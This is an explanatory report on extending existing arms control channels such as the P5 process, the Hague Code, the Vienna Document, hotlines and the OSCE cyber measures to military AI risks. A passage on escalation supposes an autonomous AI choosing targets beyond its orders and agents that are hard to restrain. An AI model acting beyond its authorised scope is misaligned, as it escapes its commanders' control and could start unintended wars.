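# Using existing arms control forums to reduce military AI risks without a new treaty

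## The forums, the risks and the difference between a treaty and a political commitment

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces. The term covers software that sorts intelligence or proposes plans to a commander, as well as autonomous weapons and cyber operations. One danger is that a machine's error, or one government's wrong guess about what another's machines can do, could start a war that neither side wanted. One proposal for lowering that risk is for governments to extend diplomatic channels they built for other purposes to AI now, without waiting for a new treaty. The five recognised nuclear powers already meet to discuss doctrine. Some three-quarters of the world's governments have signed up to a code under which they announce missile launches, states across Europe tell one another about large military exercises, and several pairs of rivals keep hotlines.

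Versions of the idea differ in ambition. Miotto, in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states inside and outside Europe should model AI measures on the European rules for military openness. Chatham House (2026), writing about nuclear risk in general, lists updating existing agreements first among three actions for policymakers. Romansky (2025), in *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence*, starts from the deadlock in global talks on military AI and turns to smaller, less demanding steps. The alternative is to negotiate a new agreement. Doubts about that option centre on cheating. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a 2025 article in the Texas National Security Review, contrasts missile silos, which satellites can photograph, with computer code, whose purpose a determined government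 could disguise even from on-site inspectors.

### Four channels

The P5 are China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the only nuclear-weapon states under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Their delegates held their first conference on confidence-building in London in September 2009, according to the joint statements in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), and have kept meeting under a rotating chair. Nuclear doctrine, meaning what each state's weapons are for and when it might use them, has recently been a main subject of the meetings.

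The Hague Code of Conduct dates from November 2002. Subscribing states promise to give notice of ballistic missile and space launches and to outline their missile policies once a year. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) puts the number of subscribers at 145.

The Vienna Document is a set of rules among the members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, the United States and Canada. Members notify one another of large exercises, exchange data on their forces and receive inspectors. A government that sees unusual troop movements nearby can ask for an explanation, and members send their messages over a dedicated network.

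A crisis hotline is a standing communication link that two governments or military commands can use when they need to explain an incident quickly. The United States and the Soviet Union set up the best-known one in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis.

| Channel | Began | Members | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| P5 process | 2009 | China, France, Russia, United Kingdom, United States | No founding treaty; meetings and joint statements |
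| Hague Code of Conduct | 2002 | 145 states, without China | Politically binding |
| Vienna Document | 1990; current version 2011 | 57 OSCE states | Politically binding |
| Crisis hotlines | 1963 (Washington–Moscow) | Usually two states | Varies; the Washington–Moscow link rests on legally binding agreements |
| US–Russian launch notification agreement | 1988 | Russia, United States | Legally binding |

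China belongs to the P5 but not to the Hague Code or the OSCE. An AI measure adopted in either of those two forums could therefore cover the United States and Russia but leave out China, which has the third-largest nuclear arsenal.

Notices under different arms control agreements already go through the same office. In June 2012 American officials showed P5 delegates the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in the State Department, where a single communications centre handled notices under the Hague Code, the Vienna Document and the New START nuclear treaty. A notice about AI would be one more message format for the officers there, but agreeing on what it should contain is harder.

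### Openness, limits and bans

Most of what passes through these channels is what diplomats call confidence-building measures. These are steps, such as notifying, explaining or inviting observers, that make one state less likely to misread another without requiring either to give up weapons. The phrase entered European diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, whose signatories said they were "determined to strengthen confidence among them" in the *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*.

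A limit caps the number or quality of weapons a state may have, while a ban rules out a whole category. In Europe after 1990, the Vienna Document committed states to transparency, and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe set ceilings on tanks, artillery, aircraft and other heavy equipment. The Hamburg peace research institute IFSH notes wide agreement that the Vienna Document could complement that treaty but never replace it.

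In military AI, a confidence-building measure might be a notice that next month's exercise will include a swarm of autonomous drones. A limit would cap the size of the swarm. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* contains a proposal that military officials in nuclear-armed states report regularly on the AI tools they use in nuclear operations, and that independent auditors check their practice. The reports would be a confidence-building measure if they went to other governments. The audits come closer to verification, which means using evidence, rather than a state's word, to check that the state is keeping a commitment.

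Real texts mix the types. *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2002), the official text of the Hague Code, mostly concerns notices and declarations, but subscribers also promise "maximum possible restraint" in developing, testing and deploying ballistic missiles. That promise sets no numerical limit, so nobody can identify exactly when a state broke it. Under another clause, announcing a launch does not justify the missile programme behind it. Anyone drafting an AI measure would probably want a similar clause, since some governments will suspect that a system for announcing autonomous weapons is meant to legitimise them.

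### Promises with and without the force of law

Governments make politically binding commitments to one another, but nobody can enforce them as treaty law. A legally binding commitment creates obligations under international law, whatever the text is called, so agreements and protocols can be as binding as treaties. *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, adds a looser form, the political declaration, in which leaders state a shared view.

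Either a political commitment or a treaty can require a state to give notice of a missile launch. When Russia tells the United States about a coming test, it meets a political commitment under the Hague Code and a legal duty under the 1988 agreement between the two countries. Russia and China have a bilateral arrangement for launch notifications, as do India and Pakistan. New START, while it lasted, was a far larger legal notification system. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications about their nuclear weapons in fifteen years, Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists told NPR in *For the first time in decades* (2026). Hotlines can also have a legal basis. The memorandum establishing the 1963 link between Washington and Moscow entered into force on the day the two governments signed it and appears in the official American treaty series.

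Using an existing forum can therefore still require legal changes. If the United States and Russia decided to announce tests of AI-guided missiles under their 1988 agreement, they might well have to amend a legal instrument, with whatever approval each country's constitution requires. Conversely, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States opened for endorsement in November 2023, was a new text but not legally binding. The choice between an old forum and a new one is separate from the choice between a legal commitment and a political one, though the debate about military AI often treats them as the same.

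Breaking a treaty has more serious consequences than breaking a political commitment, because the state has violated international law and other parties may respond in kind. But a treaty does not guarantee compliance. President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, three years before the treaty was due to expire, and American inspectors could not prevent it.

### What armed forces do with AI now

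Much of the fear concerns nuclear command systems, meaning the people, sensors, networks and procedures that warn of attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. Because of secrecy, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for any particular task in nuclear command. Shanahan (2025), a former American general, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems or into formal decisions on nuclear use.

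A year later, Paul Scharre and Michael Depp, two American analysts, told War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon was bringing AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command networks, though nuclear work had become a lower priority. The department focused on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions, and American forces had used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in Iran.

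So the documented wartime use has been in systems adjacent to nuclear command, which is only partly reassuring. Shanahan points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred nuclear command systems, and that a much larger number of ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could. He regards the spread of AI into these adjacent systems as all but certain, and worries that a president might never learn that software had shaped the briefing. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes a rapid integration of AI into "nuclear and nuclear-related" weapon systems. This seems to contradict Shanahan mostly because it includes "nuclear-related" systems.

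### How military AI could start or worsen a crisis

Part of the danger is that military AI could leave leaders less time to decide. A government whose missiles sit in known silos may have to choose between firing them and losing them, and Shanahan notes that if it plans to launch on warning of an attack, it may have only minutes. Software that finds targets and drafts strike plans faster also shortens the other side's decision time, because a rival must respond sooner to an opponent that can act sooner. General Anthony Cotton, as head of US Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. *Trust by Design?* (2025), a Canadian policy brief, treats shorter decision time as an effect that military AI is already having. But Su, Wan and their co-authors observe that AI could also give leaders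 longer to think, because a machine that reads sensor data faster might spot a real attack earlier. Much depends on whether commanders use the minutes they gain to think or to move first.

False warnings have a longer record. In November 1979 someone loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer, which caused a false alarm. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* argues that an AI assigned to combine all the sensor data and judge whether an attack was under way would almost certainly have called this one real, because a good training tape supplies the same data as a real attack. The way to catch the error was to look beyond the sensors. In 1983 a partly automated Soviet system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm to be false.

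Neither machine was AI in today's sense, so the two incidents support the worry only by analogy. Su, Wan and colleagues give reasons to think that machine learning could increase the danger. There have been too few nuclear crises to provide much training data, and the models are opaque when operators most need to know why an alarm went off. People also tend to defer to a computer's conclusion, especially under time pressure. A false alarm is most dangerous in a country that plans to fire on warning. A government that gave up its silo-based missiles would have less reason to act on a mistaken signal, with or without AI.

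An autonomous system might also do something its commanders never intended. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a scenario in which a government authorises an AI to attack satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons, and some of those satellites also serve the enemy's nuclear forces. The enemy could mistake the attack for the start of a nuclear strike. The AI in this scenario stays within its authority, which its government defined too broadly. An AI that chose targets beyond its orders would look the same to the enemy, and its own government might be slow to find out. Shanahan worries about AI agents, programs that take a series of actions on their own initiative. He argues that telling an agent what to do is much easier than enforcing what it must never do. He expected armed forces to adopt agents, but the rapid uptake when he wrote was commercial, and he bases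 his argument on how agents behave and cites no military accident. Diplomats have debated autonomous weapons for years in separate talks, which have focused more on the conduct of war than on accidental escalation.

AI could also make it easier to find the nuclear forces that states hide. Submarines at sea and missile launchers on trucks are hard to locate, so a country that has them can expect to strike back after a surprise attack. If an adversary could reliably locate them by combining AI with advanced sensors, the country would be less sure it could retaliate and would have much less reason to stay calm in a crisis. *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Su, Chernavskikh and Wan, 2025) describes how AI could guide long-range conventional missiles and improve the tracking of mobile nuclear launchers, so a state might fear for its deterrent even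 if no nuclear weapon were aimed at it. A government with that fear could adopt launch on warning, which would make short decision times and false alarms more dangerous.

It is not publicly known how close any navy has come to this. There are physical reasons for doubt, because AI can only find patterns in data that sensors have collected, and submarines are hard to detect underwater. But states can fear this capability without proof that it exists. Shanahan makes a related point about command systems, where the mere belief that a rival is handing decisions to machines could be destabilising.

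Confidence-building measures suit some of these dangers better than others. A state whose drone has strayed wants its neighbour to know it was a mistake, and can use a hotline to say so. A call can also help with a false alarm, if there is time to make it. The measures are less suited to submarine tracking, because a navy that has learned to find its rival's submarines gains nothing by explaining how, and an honest explanation would make the rival more afraid.

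### The end of New START

New START, signed by Presidents Obama and Medvedev in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without a binding cap for the first time in more than half a century (Los Angeles Times, *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, 2026). The two governments have not agreed on a successor.

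Inspections under the treaty stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. When Putin suspended Russia's participation in 2023, he promised only to respect the caps. In September 2025 he offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump did not take up the offer. He wanted a new treaty that included China, which refused on the ground that its arsenal is far smaller. Daily Sabah puts China's stockpile at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. Foreign minister Sergey Lavrov then told the Russian parliament that Moscow would keep to the old limits for as long as the United States did, according to TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026). This is a minimal political commitment, made by one side on a condition, with nobody verifying it.

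Woolf, in *Four options for arms control after New START*, lists the insight gained from treaty monitoring among the losses from the treaty's lapse, alongside the limits themselves. Without declared data, American and Russian leaders have to rely more on their own satellites and analysts. The Pentagon has been adopting AI for intelligence analysis, so software may play a growing part in how each side assesses the other, just when there is less official information to correct those assessments.

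On the day the treaty ended, American and Russian officials agreed to restore a high-level military dialogue that had lapsed in 2021. On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in the Chinese city of Shenzhen and issued a joint declaration. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) describes it as symbolic. The three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no date for it, and they announced no arms control talks. Putin said afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Trump told NBC that he had also discussed artificial intelligence with Xi, and that they had agreed guardrails were a good thing.

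## How a forum takes on a new subject, and what happened when cyber risks were added

"Adding AI" to a forum can mean changing the part of its mandate that sets which subjects members may discuss, what kinds of decision they may take, or what each of them must do afterwards. A mandate can be permissive on one of these and strict on another.

Ambassadors to the OSCE may raise almost any subject. The OSCE's *1092nd Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2016) records one day's business in the organisation's regular decision-making body. Ukraine raised Russian aggression, the European Union raised press freedom in Turkey, and the chair appealed for candidates for an observer post on the Russian border. Reaching a decision is much harder, because any one of the 57 members can block it. The main decision that day, on cyber security, let each government choose how far to carry it out.

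The American and Soviet risk reduction centres, by contrast, had a narrow mandate. In 1983 a working group started by US senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed centres where the two sides would discuss nuclear doctrine and stay in close contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism. The 1987 agreement created only a secure link for sending notices that other agreements required. Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for narrowing the plan. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, cite CIA reports that the American delegation had suggested wider uses, including notices of military exercises, and that the Soviet delegation insisted on nuclear matters only.

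The centres' narrow mandate was easy to extend. Their staff carry messages and don't negotiate, so governments could agree on a new kind of notice elsewhere and send it over the same link. By 1997 the American centre was handling notices about conventional and chemical weapons, and by 2023 it served 13 treaties and agreements. Gottemoeller and Zhukov attribute this growth to the original limits on the centres' role. If they are right, AI may be easiest to add to a channel that members don't use for negotiation.

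### Five routes

A government that wants a forum to deal with AI has about five options, listed here in rough order from easiest to hardest.

| Route | Who must agree | What one objector can stop |
|---|---|---|
| New agenda item | The chair and, in some forums, every member | The formal item, though not a delegation's own statement on the subject |
| Agreed reading of existing text | Every state that is to follow the reading | Its application to the objector; between two parties, the whole reading |
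| Voluntary practice among willing members | Only the states taking part | Nothing, unless the practice needs shared equipment or funds |
| Consensus decision or annex | Every member | The whole decision |
| Formal amendment | Whoever the treaty's amendment clause names, often every party, and then many national legislatures | Often the whole amendment; otherwise its application to the objector |

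Discussing a new subject is easy and commits no state to anything. In May 2026 the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the annual meeting of the Hague Code's subscribers that an advisory board was looking for ways to strengthen existing transparency measures and develop new ones, including for emerging technologies (Nakamitsu, 2026, *Annual meeting of subscribing States to the Hague Code of Conduct*). She did not ask the subscribers for a decision, but a speech like that can prepare states for a later proposal.

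Agreeing on how to read an existing treaty goes further, without changing its text. *Modernizing Arms Control* (Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the laws of war. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check whether a new weapon, or a new "means or method of warfare", would be lawful. States could agree that the phrase includes decision-support systems, the software that helps commanders decide. Each state that accepted this reading would then have to review such software before using it. But legal reviews are internal, so a rival would learn nothing from them unless the government published the results.

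Some treaties provide for new technology in advance. Under Article V of New START, either party could bring "a new kind of strategic offensive arm" to the treaty's joint commission. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, discusses the clause as a way of dealing with hypersonic weapons. It would have helped less with AI, because AI guidance does not make a missile a new kind of arm, and planning software is hardly an arm at all. The clause also gave a party only the right to raise the matter, with no guarantee of the outcome it wanted, and it lapsed with the treaty.

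Voluntary practice is the only route that an objector cannot veto, because two governments can begin on their own. However, the state they worry about most may stay out. They may also need to use something that belongs to all members, which requires the others' agreement. OSCE members began to consider in 2013 whether they could send cyber messages over the organisation's existing communications network, and did not approve that use until 2017.

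A consensus decision is politically binding and needs no ratification, so it can take effect the day governments adopt it. Amending a treaty is slower, and domestic opposition can stop it. In the United States, 34 of the 100 senators are enough to block a treaty. Péczeli explains that a legally binding text gives governments a basis for sharing sensitive data, carrying out inspections and settling disputes, and makes it harder for them to walk away. Informal measures are faster, cheaper and easier to revise when the technology changes, but they are also easier to ignore.

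### Washington and Moscow in 2013

Cyber security is the closest precedent for AI. Governments faced a fast-changing technology that they could not count or inspect, and they addressed its risks through channels they had built for missiles and troops, without amending a treaty.

On 17 June 2013, after two years of talks between their officials, Obama and Putin announced measures on "information and communications technologies", diplomats' term for cyber (*Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin*, 2013). The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three links. The two countries' computer emergency teams, which respond to attacks on networks, would exchange data on malicious software that seemed to come from the other's territory. Officials could send formal questions about a serious incident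 through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which were staffed around the clock. If an incident became a crisis, the White House cyber coordinator could speak directly to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council over a voice line attached to the existing hotline.

The presidents also created a working group to assess new threats and propose further steps. It first met in Washington that November, according to the White House's *Joint Statement on the Inaugural Meeting of the U.S.-Russia Bilateral Presidential Commission*. The two militaries had already exchanged unclassified strategy papers on cyber matters.

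The working group did not last. Russia seized Crimea a few months after the group first met, and interface, a think tank, dates the end of the bilateral arrangement to 2014. The risk-reduction link, however, was still carrying cyber messages in 2016. According to Security Affairs' *Putin proposes new information security collaboration to US*, Putin proposed in September 2020 to restore a regular high-level dialogue on information security and to keep the channels through the centres and the emergency teams in continuous operation. His wording suggests that Moscow thought the talks had ended but the channels still existed. A link is easier to maintain than a working group because it needs only a few duty officers on each side, rather than senior officials willing to be seen meeting.

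### The message of October 2016

The first known use of the cyber channel came in the last days of the 2016 American presidential campaign. Hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails, and someone had been scanning state election systems. President Obama confronted Putin in person at a summit in China in September, and on 7 October the US government publicly blamed the email thefts on the Russian government. On 31 October the administration sent a written message over the risk-reduction link. According to NBC News, the administration said in it that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace, and that the United States would hold Russia to that law.

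The Senate Intelligence Committee, which later investigated the government's response, counted eight messages in the exchange, four from each side. Only three had any substance. The Americans followed their first message with technical details of the hacking, and Moscow replied that it was not involved and had also been a target of some of the activity. Putin had already been warned in person, but Obama's national security adviser, Susan Rice, told the committee that the administration also used this line because the Russians often complained that Washington was bypassing official channels. Using the line addressed that complaint without raising tensions. In public, Putin's spokesman played down the system as an ordinary line for phone calls between leaders, a description that VOA rated false.

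It is hard to credit the message with any effect on Russian behaviour. Some officials believed that the American warnings, especially the one in China, had discouraged Moscow from tampering with the vote itself. But the committee also records that Russian military intelligence was still probing county election websites in October. Days before the vote on 8 November, Russian military intelligence officers sent more than a hundred emails carrying malicious software to election officials in Florida. The attempts therefore continued around the time of the message, and perhaps after it.

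The channel worked in 2016. The United States used it to send Russia an accusation with evidence attached, which Russia could not dismiss as a forgery or a leak, and Russia answered. The problem was that the two governments had set up the link for incidents that one of them might misunderstand, and American intelligence agencies thought they understood this one very well. A message sent over the same link on 11 September 2001 shows the intended use. The United States had raised the alert level of its forces, and it told Russia that it was not the target. The message was true, so both governments wanted Russia to believe it.

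### Sixteen voluntary measures

While the two presidents were settling their arrangement, OSCE members were negotiating one for the whole organisation. They set up a working group in April 2012 and adopted 11 confidence-building measures in December 2013, the first that any regional organisation had agreed on cyber risks. They added five more in March 2016 and have added none since. In 2017 they decided to concentrate on using the 16 they had.

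The 2014–2016 negotiation on cyber risks is encouraging for anyone who wants to add AI, because it succeeded while Russia and the West were in open conflict over Ukraine. An American chaired the working group, and Germany, which held the OSCE chairmanship in 2016, brokered the compromise. Russia told the other delegations that the result proved consensus was possible "regardless of the political situation".

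Agreement required weaker wording, and some form of the word "voluntary" appears in 14 of the 16 measures. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2016) listed their voluntary nature among the main Russian positions reflected in the text. Under the first measure, for instance, governments share their views on cyber threats, and each decides how much to share. OSCE's *Our mandate on cyber/ICT security* describes the set as non-binding, but also as a political commitment by all 57 states.

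Two of the firmest promises in the text are also among the best kept. Members "will nominate a contact point" for cyber matters, a clause with no qualification, and their experts will meet at least three times a year. The experts actually meet about four times a year. Around 60 per cent of members had named a contact by 2015, and now all but one have, according to Helene Pleil's measure-by-measure study for interface, *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*. The firm wording may have helped. But these promises also take little effort to keep, and anyone can see whether a government has kept them, so their success doesn't show that firmer wording would have led members to keep the others.

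OSCE staff test the network of contacts twice a year. In the simplest test, contacts have 24 hours to confirm that their details are right. In harder ones, they have 48 hours to deal with an invented attack that crosses borders. The contacts also meet every year, although attendance has fallen. The OSCE counted 86 people from 51 states at the fourth meeting, in 2024, and 69 from 41 states a year later. In June 2026 the total was 63, again from 41 states.

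Governments have used the network for real incidents a few times. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an attack. The Czech Republic warned other members about attacks on hospitals during the pandemic. Since May 2022, Germany has regularly passed on details of major incidents, including one in 2023 that hit a company running computer systems for local councils in North Rhine-Westphalia. The United States first used the OSCE's system of cyber notices to report the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers entered government networks through a software supplier.

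Most of these were useful warnings to everyone. The third measure bears most directly on the danger of war, because it lets a state that suspects another of an attack ask for consultations before it reacts. Germany and Switzerland worked out a procedure, and members rehearsed it in 2024 and 2025. On the strength of those rehearsals, interface rates the measure as "widely implemented", which seems generous because nobody has ever used it in a real case. No published case shows two hostile governments clearing up a suspected attack. There may be successes that nobody outside has heard of, since OSCE staff do not track how often governments use the contact list and a discreet consultation might leave no public trace.

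The ninth measure illustrates the difficulty of agreeing on definitions. Members were to share their national definitions of cyber terms and eventually agree on a common glossary. In 2020 a team of university students extracted more than 1,800 terms from 225 official documents. The list has since grown to more than 2,000, and its Serbian organisers have dropped the idea of a consensus version. Governments disagreed even about the name of the field, so the OSCE compromised on "cyber/ICT security". The measures worked about as well without agreed definitions, presumably because a contact officer can report an attack without deciding what counts as a cyberweapon.

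Progress at the United Nations was slower. UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) traces the idea of a worldwide directory of cyber contacts to expert reports of 2013 and 2015. The directory did not open until about 2024. By then the OSCE had been running its own directory for years. It had fewer states to persuade and a staff to keep the list current.

### From incidents to components

Governments that distrusted each other added cyber risks to existing forums by consensus and without a treaty, which removes one doubt about extending those forums to AI. The OSCE adopted its first cyber measures only about 20 months after creating the working group. Work on AI could reuse much of what they set up. Listing named officials for military AI would take little effort, and so would regularly testing whether they answer. An AI working group could also adapt the nine standard message forms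 that members agreed on for the cyber measures, which include forms for reporting an incident and for expressing concern.

Conditions are worse now than in 2016. OSCE members have added no cyber measures since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, although they had already decided in 2017 to stop adding them. China took no part in either scheme. It made a separate agreement with the United States in 2015, mainly about cybercrime and espionage, in which each country promised to give timely answers to the other's requests for information.

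A deeper difficulty is that AI is a component rather than an event like a cyber incident. When a network fails or leaks, it does so at a certain time, and the victim can ask another government about it. Persi Paoli and colleagues class AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the steam engine, and no government runs a notification system for incidents involving electricity.

Suppose that an armed drone crosses a border because its navigation software has failed. The neighbouring state cannot tell that AI was involved, and the drone's owner may need weeks to find out whether the fault lay in a trained model, a bad map or a broken sensor. Officials do not need to know the cause to say over a hotline that nobody ordered the flight. If they had to establish that this was an "AI incident" before they could send the right form, they would lose the hours in which an explanation matters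 most.

Adding AI to the notices that each forum already handles probably makes more sense than creating a separate class of AI notices, which would be harder to define and easier to evade. For instance, a state giving notice of an exercise with autonomous vehicles could tell other forces how to expect the vehicles to behave. But this approach would require more negotiations. Cyber needed one working group in the OSCE, whereas AI in missiles, ground forces and warning systems belongs to different forums with different members, and each forum would have to make its own change. Péczeli similarly argues that no single agreement could cover all emerging technologies, so governments should tailor measures to particular technologies, uses or effects.

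A few measures do concern AI itself. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that governments publish their national rules for AI in military decision support, which would be a fairly easy first step and would give other countries a model. Under the OSCE's seventh cyber measure, members are similarly asked to share national strategies and policies, and by 2019 they had posted more than 200 documents on a shared platform. Use of the platform has since fallen somewhat. Published rules are useful because they show neighbours what a government says its forces will do, but they reveal little about how a given system behaves.

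It is also unclear who would serve as the contacts for military AI. The technical contacts in the cyber network mostly come from computer emergency teams, which handle incidents every day and were already used to exchanging warnings across borders. Military AI has no equivalent profession, and knowledge of a system is spread among the unit that operates it, the ministry that bought it and the company that built it. Much of that knowledge is secret. A contact officer in a defence ministry might therefore be easy to reach but have little information to share.

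The OSCE's cyber measures hardly touch armed forces. They cover attacks on networks, crime and the protection of power grids and other infrastructure, but not what military cyber units can do. In 2021, eight years after the first measures, the physicist Jürgen Altmann proposed extending the OSCE's rules on land and air forces to cyber forces, according to the OSCE's *Dialogue and engagement needed for addressing security threats and new technologies* (2021). He added that governments would have to choose measures that took account of the greater secrecy of cyber weapons. A measure on military AI would have to start with the armed forces' own systems, which the cyber negotiators had largely avoided, so Miotto has good reason to take the Vienna Document as the model for AI.

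The cyber measures also came without verification. Inspectors cannot count malicious software as they counted tanks, because it can be copied in seconds, and a government that let outsiders examine its networks would expose its own weaknesses. Péczeli finds the same obstacles with AI. Governments adopted the cyber measures anyway because they involved sharing information and keeping in contact, which states can do without verification, and governments could do the same on AI.

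Governments would then have to decide how much of the explanation to believe. After a cyberattack, they usually have to work out whether the suspected government was responsible. The owner of an autonomous weapon will often be obvious, so they would have to work out whether anyone meant the incident to happen. A government that had sent a drone on purpose could blame the software. In 2016 American agencies could check Moscow's denial against their own intelligence. A neighbouring government told that a drone had malfunctioned might have to judge only from its flight path and whether it happened again.

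## Consultation among the nuclear powers: the P5 process

If a rival says during a crisis that its drone crossed the border by mistake, a government can judge that explanation better if it already knows how the rival uses such drones. The P5 process is one place where governments could learn this in peacetime. It is also the only regular series of talks on nuclear doctrine that brings together officials from Russia, the United States and China, which is outside both the Hague Code and the OSCE.

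### How the process works

In February 2008, Britain's defence secretary proposed the conference that the five held in London in 2009. They discussed how to verify disarmament, how to respond to nuclear accidents, and how sharing definitions and information about doctrine might help them understand one another, according to the joint statements in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *N5/P5 Conferences on Confidence Building and Nuclear Disarmament* (2026). The 2010 NPT review conference agreed on a list of disarmament steps, and the five met in Paris in 2011 to go over their progress.

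The link to the NPT has shaped the talks ever since. In *The Potential of the P5 Process*, Countryman (2025) writes that the five wanted to understand one another's nuclear postures, reassure other NPT members that the treaty was still viable, and prepare for the disarmament negotiations that Article VI obliges them to pursue. Countryman, a former American assistant secretary of state, wants the process to do more.

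The chair of the P5 process rotates among the five states about once a year, and the state holding it convenes the meetings and suggests subjects. Heads of government have never taken part. Undersecretaries or deputy foreign ministers attend the senior meetings, and ministry experts meet at a lower level.

The P5 decide everything by consensus, including matters that a chair would settle alone in many organisations. Countryman writes that disagreements over dates, venues, agendas and the rank of those attending have long given governments an excuse to meet less. All five would therefore have to agree to a formal agenda item on AI. A delegation could still, without needing the others' agreement, talk about AI while presenting its own doctrine.

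A state could try to keep AI off the agenda by arguing that it is not an NPT subject, but this objection is fairly weak. The five already discuss doctrine, and none of them can fully explain when it might use nuclear weapons without discussing the software that helps to warn of an attack. Russia's ambassador Andrey Belousov did tell the Russian state outlet Sputnik that the five had created the format for issues on the NPT review agenda (Sputnik's *Five Nuclear Powers May Hold Expert Meeting in NYC* (2026)). But he added that they settle the content of each meeting shortly beforehand, which leaves plenty of room to include AI.

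In the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), Sahil Shah writes about Britain's role and calls the process "a consultative forum, not a negotiating body". American officials have recently wanted more from it. After New START expired, a senior official said that taking arms control to the P5 was the "next logical, natural step", according to an agency report carried by Space War. If Beijing came to see the P5 process as an indirect way of drawing China into the three-way talks it had refused, Chinese officials would have good reason to say less at P5 meetings, about AI or anything else.

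### What the meetings have produced

The five publish little. These are some of the better documented meetings.

| Meeting | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| London, September 2009 | First conference; discussion of shared nuclear definitions |
| Paris, June–July 2011 | Working group on a glossary of nuclear terms |
| Washington, June 2012 | Work plan for the glossary; American briefing on the Nevada nuclear site |
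| Geneva, April 2013 | Russian–American briefing on how New START was working |
| Paris, December 2021 | Last known senior meeting; led to the statement on nuclear war |
| Riyadh, February 2024 | Working-level meeting under the Russian chair |
| Dubai, December 2024 | Expert discussion of nuclear doctrines under the Chinese chair |
| New York, October 2026 | Consultation under the French chair; content undisclosed |

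The glossary is the most tangible product. The five first discussed it in London in 2009, set up a working group led by China in 2011, and published it in 2015. No known case shows that the shared definitions prevented a misunderstanding, so their direct value is hard to judge. But the way the five wrote it is a useful precedent for AI. One state led the work while the chair moved from country to country, and the group finished a year after Russia annexed Crimea. Their work also shows that China is willing to lead a technical project in this forum.

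The doctrine exchanges have lasted longer and are harder to assess because they happen in private. After the Dubai meeting, China described the discussion as candid, and the five agreed that such talks helped to avoid miscalculation. Shah, however, says the exchanges have remained largely static, with formal presentations that do little to test how one state interprets another's posture. He sees a similar weakness in the talks on risk reduction, where officials mostly list what they regard as the causes of risk. The five assess threats so differently that they are unlikely to agree on such a list.

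The best-known joint text is the statement of 3 January 2022, in which the five affirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had agreed on this sentence in the 1980s. Senior officials settled the new statement at their December 2021 meeting, and Countryman recalls that each of the five insisted on adding words that weakened the original.

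Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after the statement. The invasion did not break the statement's terms, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and the five had said nothing about conventional war. The statement did not stop nuclear threats. In April 2026 the French foreign minister accused Russia of using nuclear rhetoric against Ukraine (France's *Statement by the Minister* (2026)). A few days later France (2026) told other NPT members that it attached the greatest importance to the 2022 statement and called on the other nuclear powers to act responsibly. Governments now use the statement as a standard for criticising one another, which has some value, though less than its signatories implied.

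Joint texts have become rare. The five issued joint positions regularly until 2016 but have been unable to since, according to the introduction to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) collection. They have also met at a lower level since the invasion of Ukraine. Countryman wrote in March 2025 that senior contact had all but stopped and that the officials who still met were two ranks lower. These officials discussed only nuclear posture and risk reduction, but theirs were the only meaningful meetings between Russian nuclear officials and their Western counterparts, and some participants found them more substantive than the senior ones. The talks were fairly frequent for a while, with five working-level meetings in the twelve months to December 2023, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *P5 Experts’ Roundtable on Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2023).

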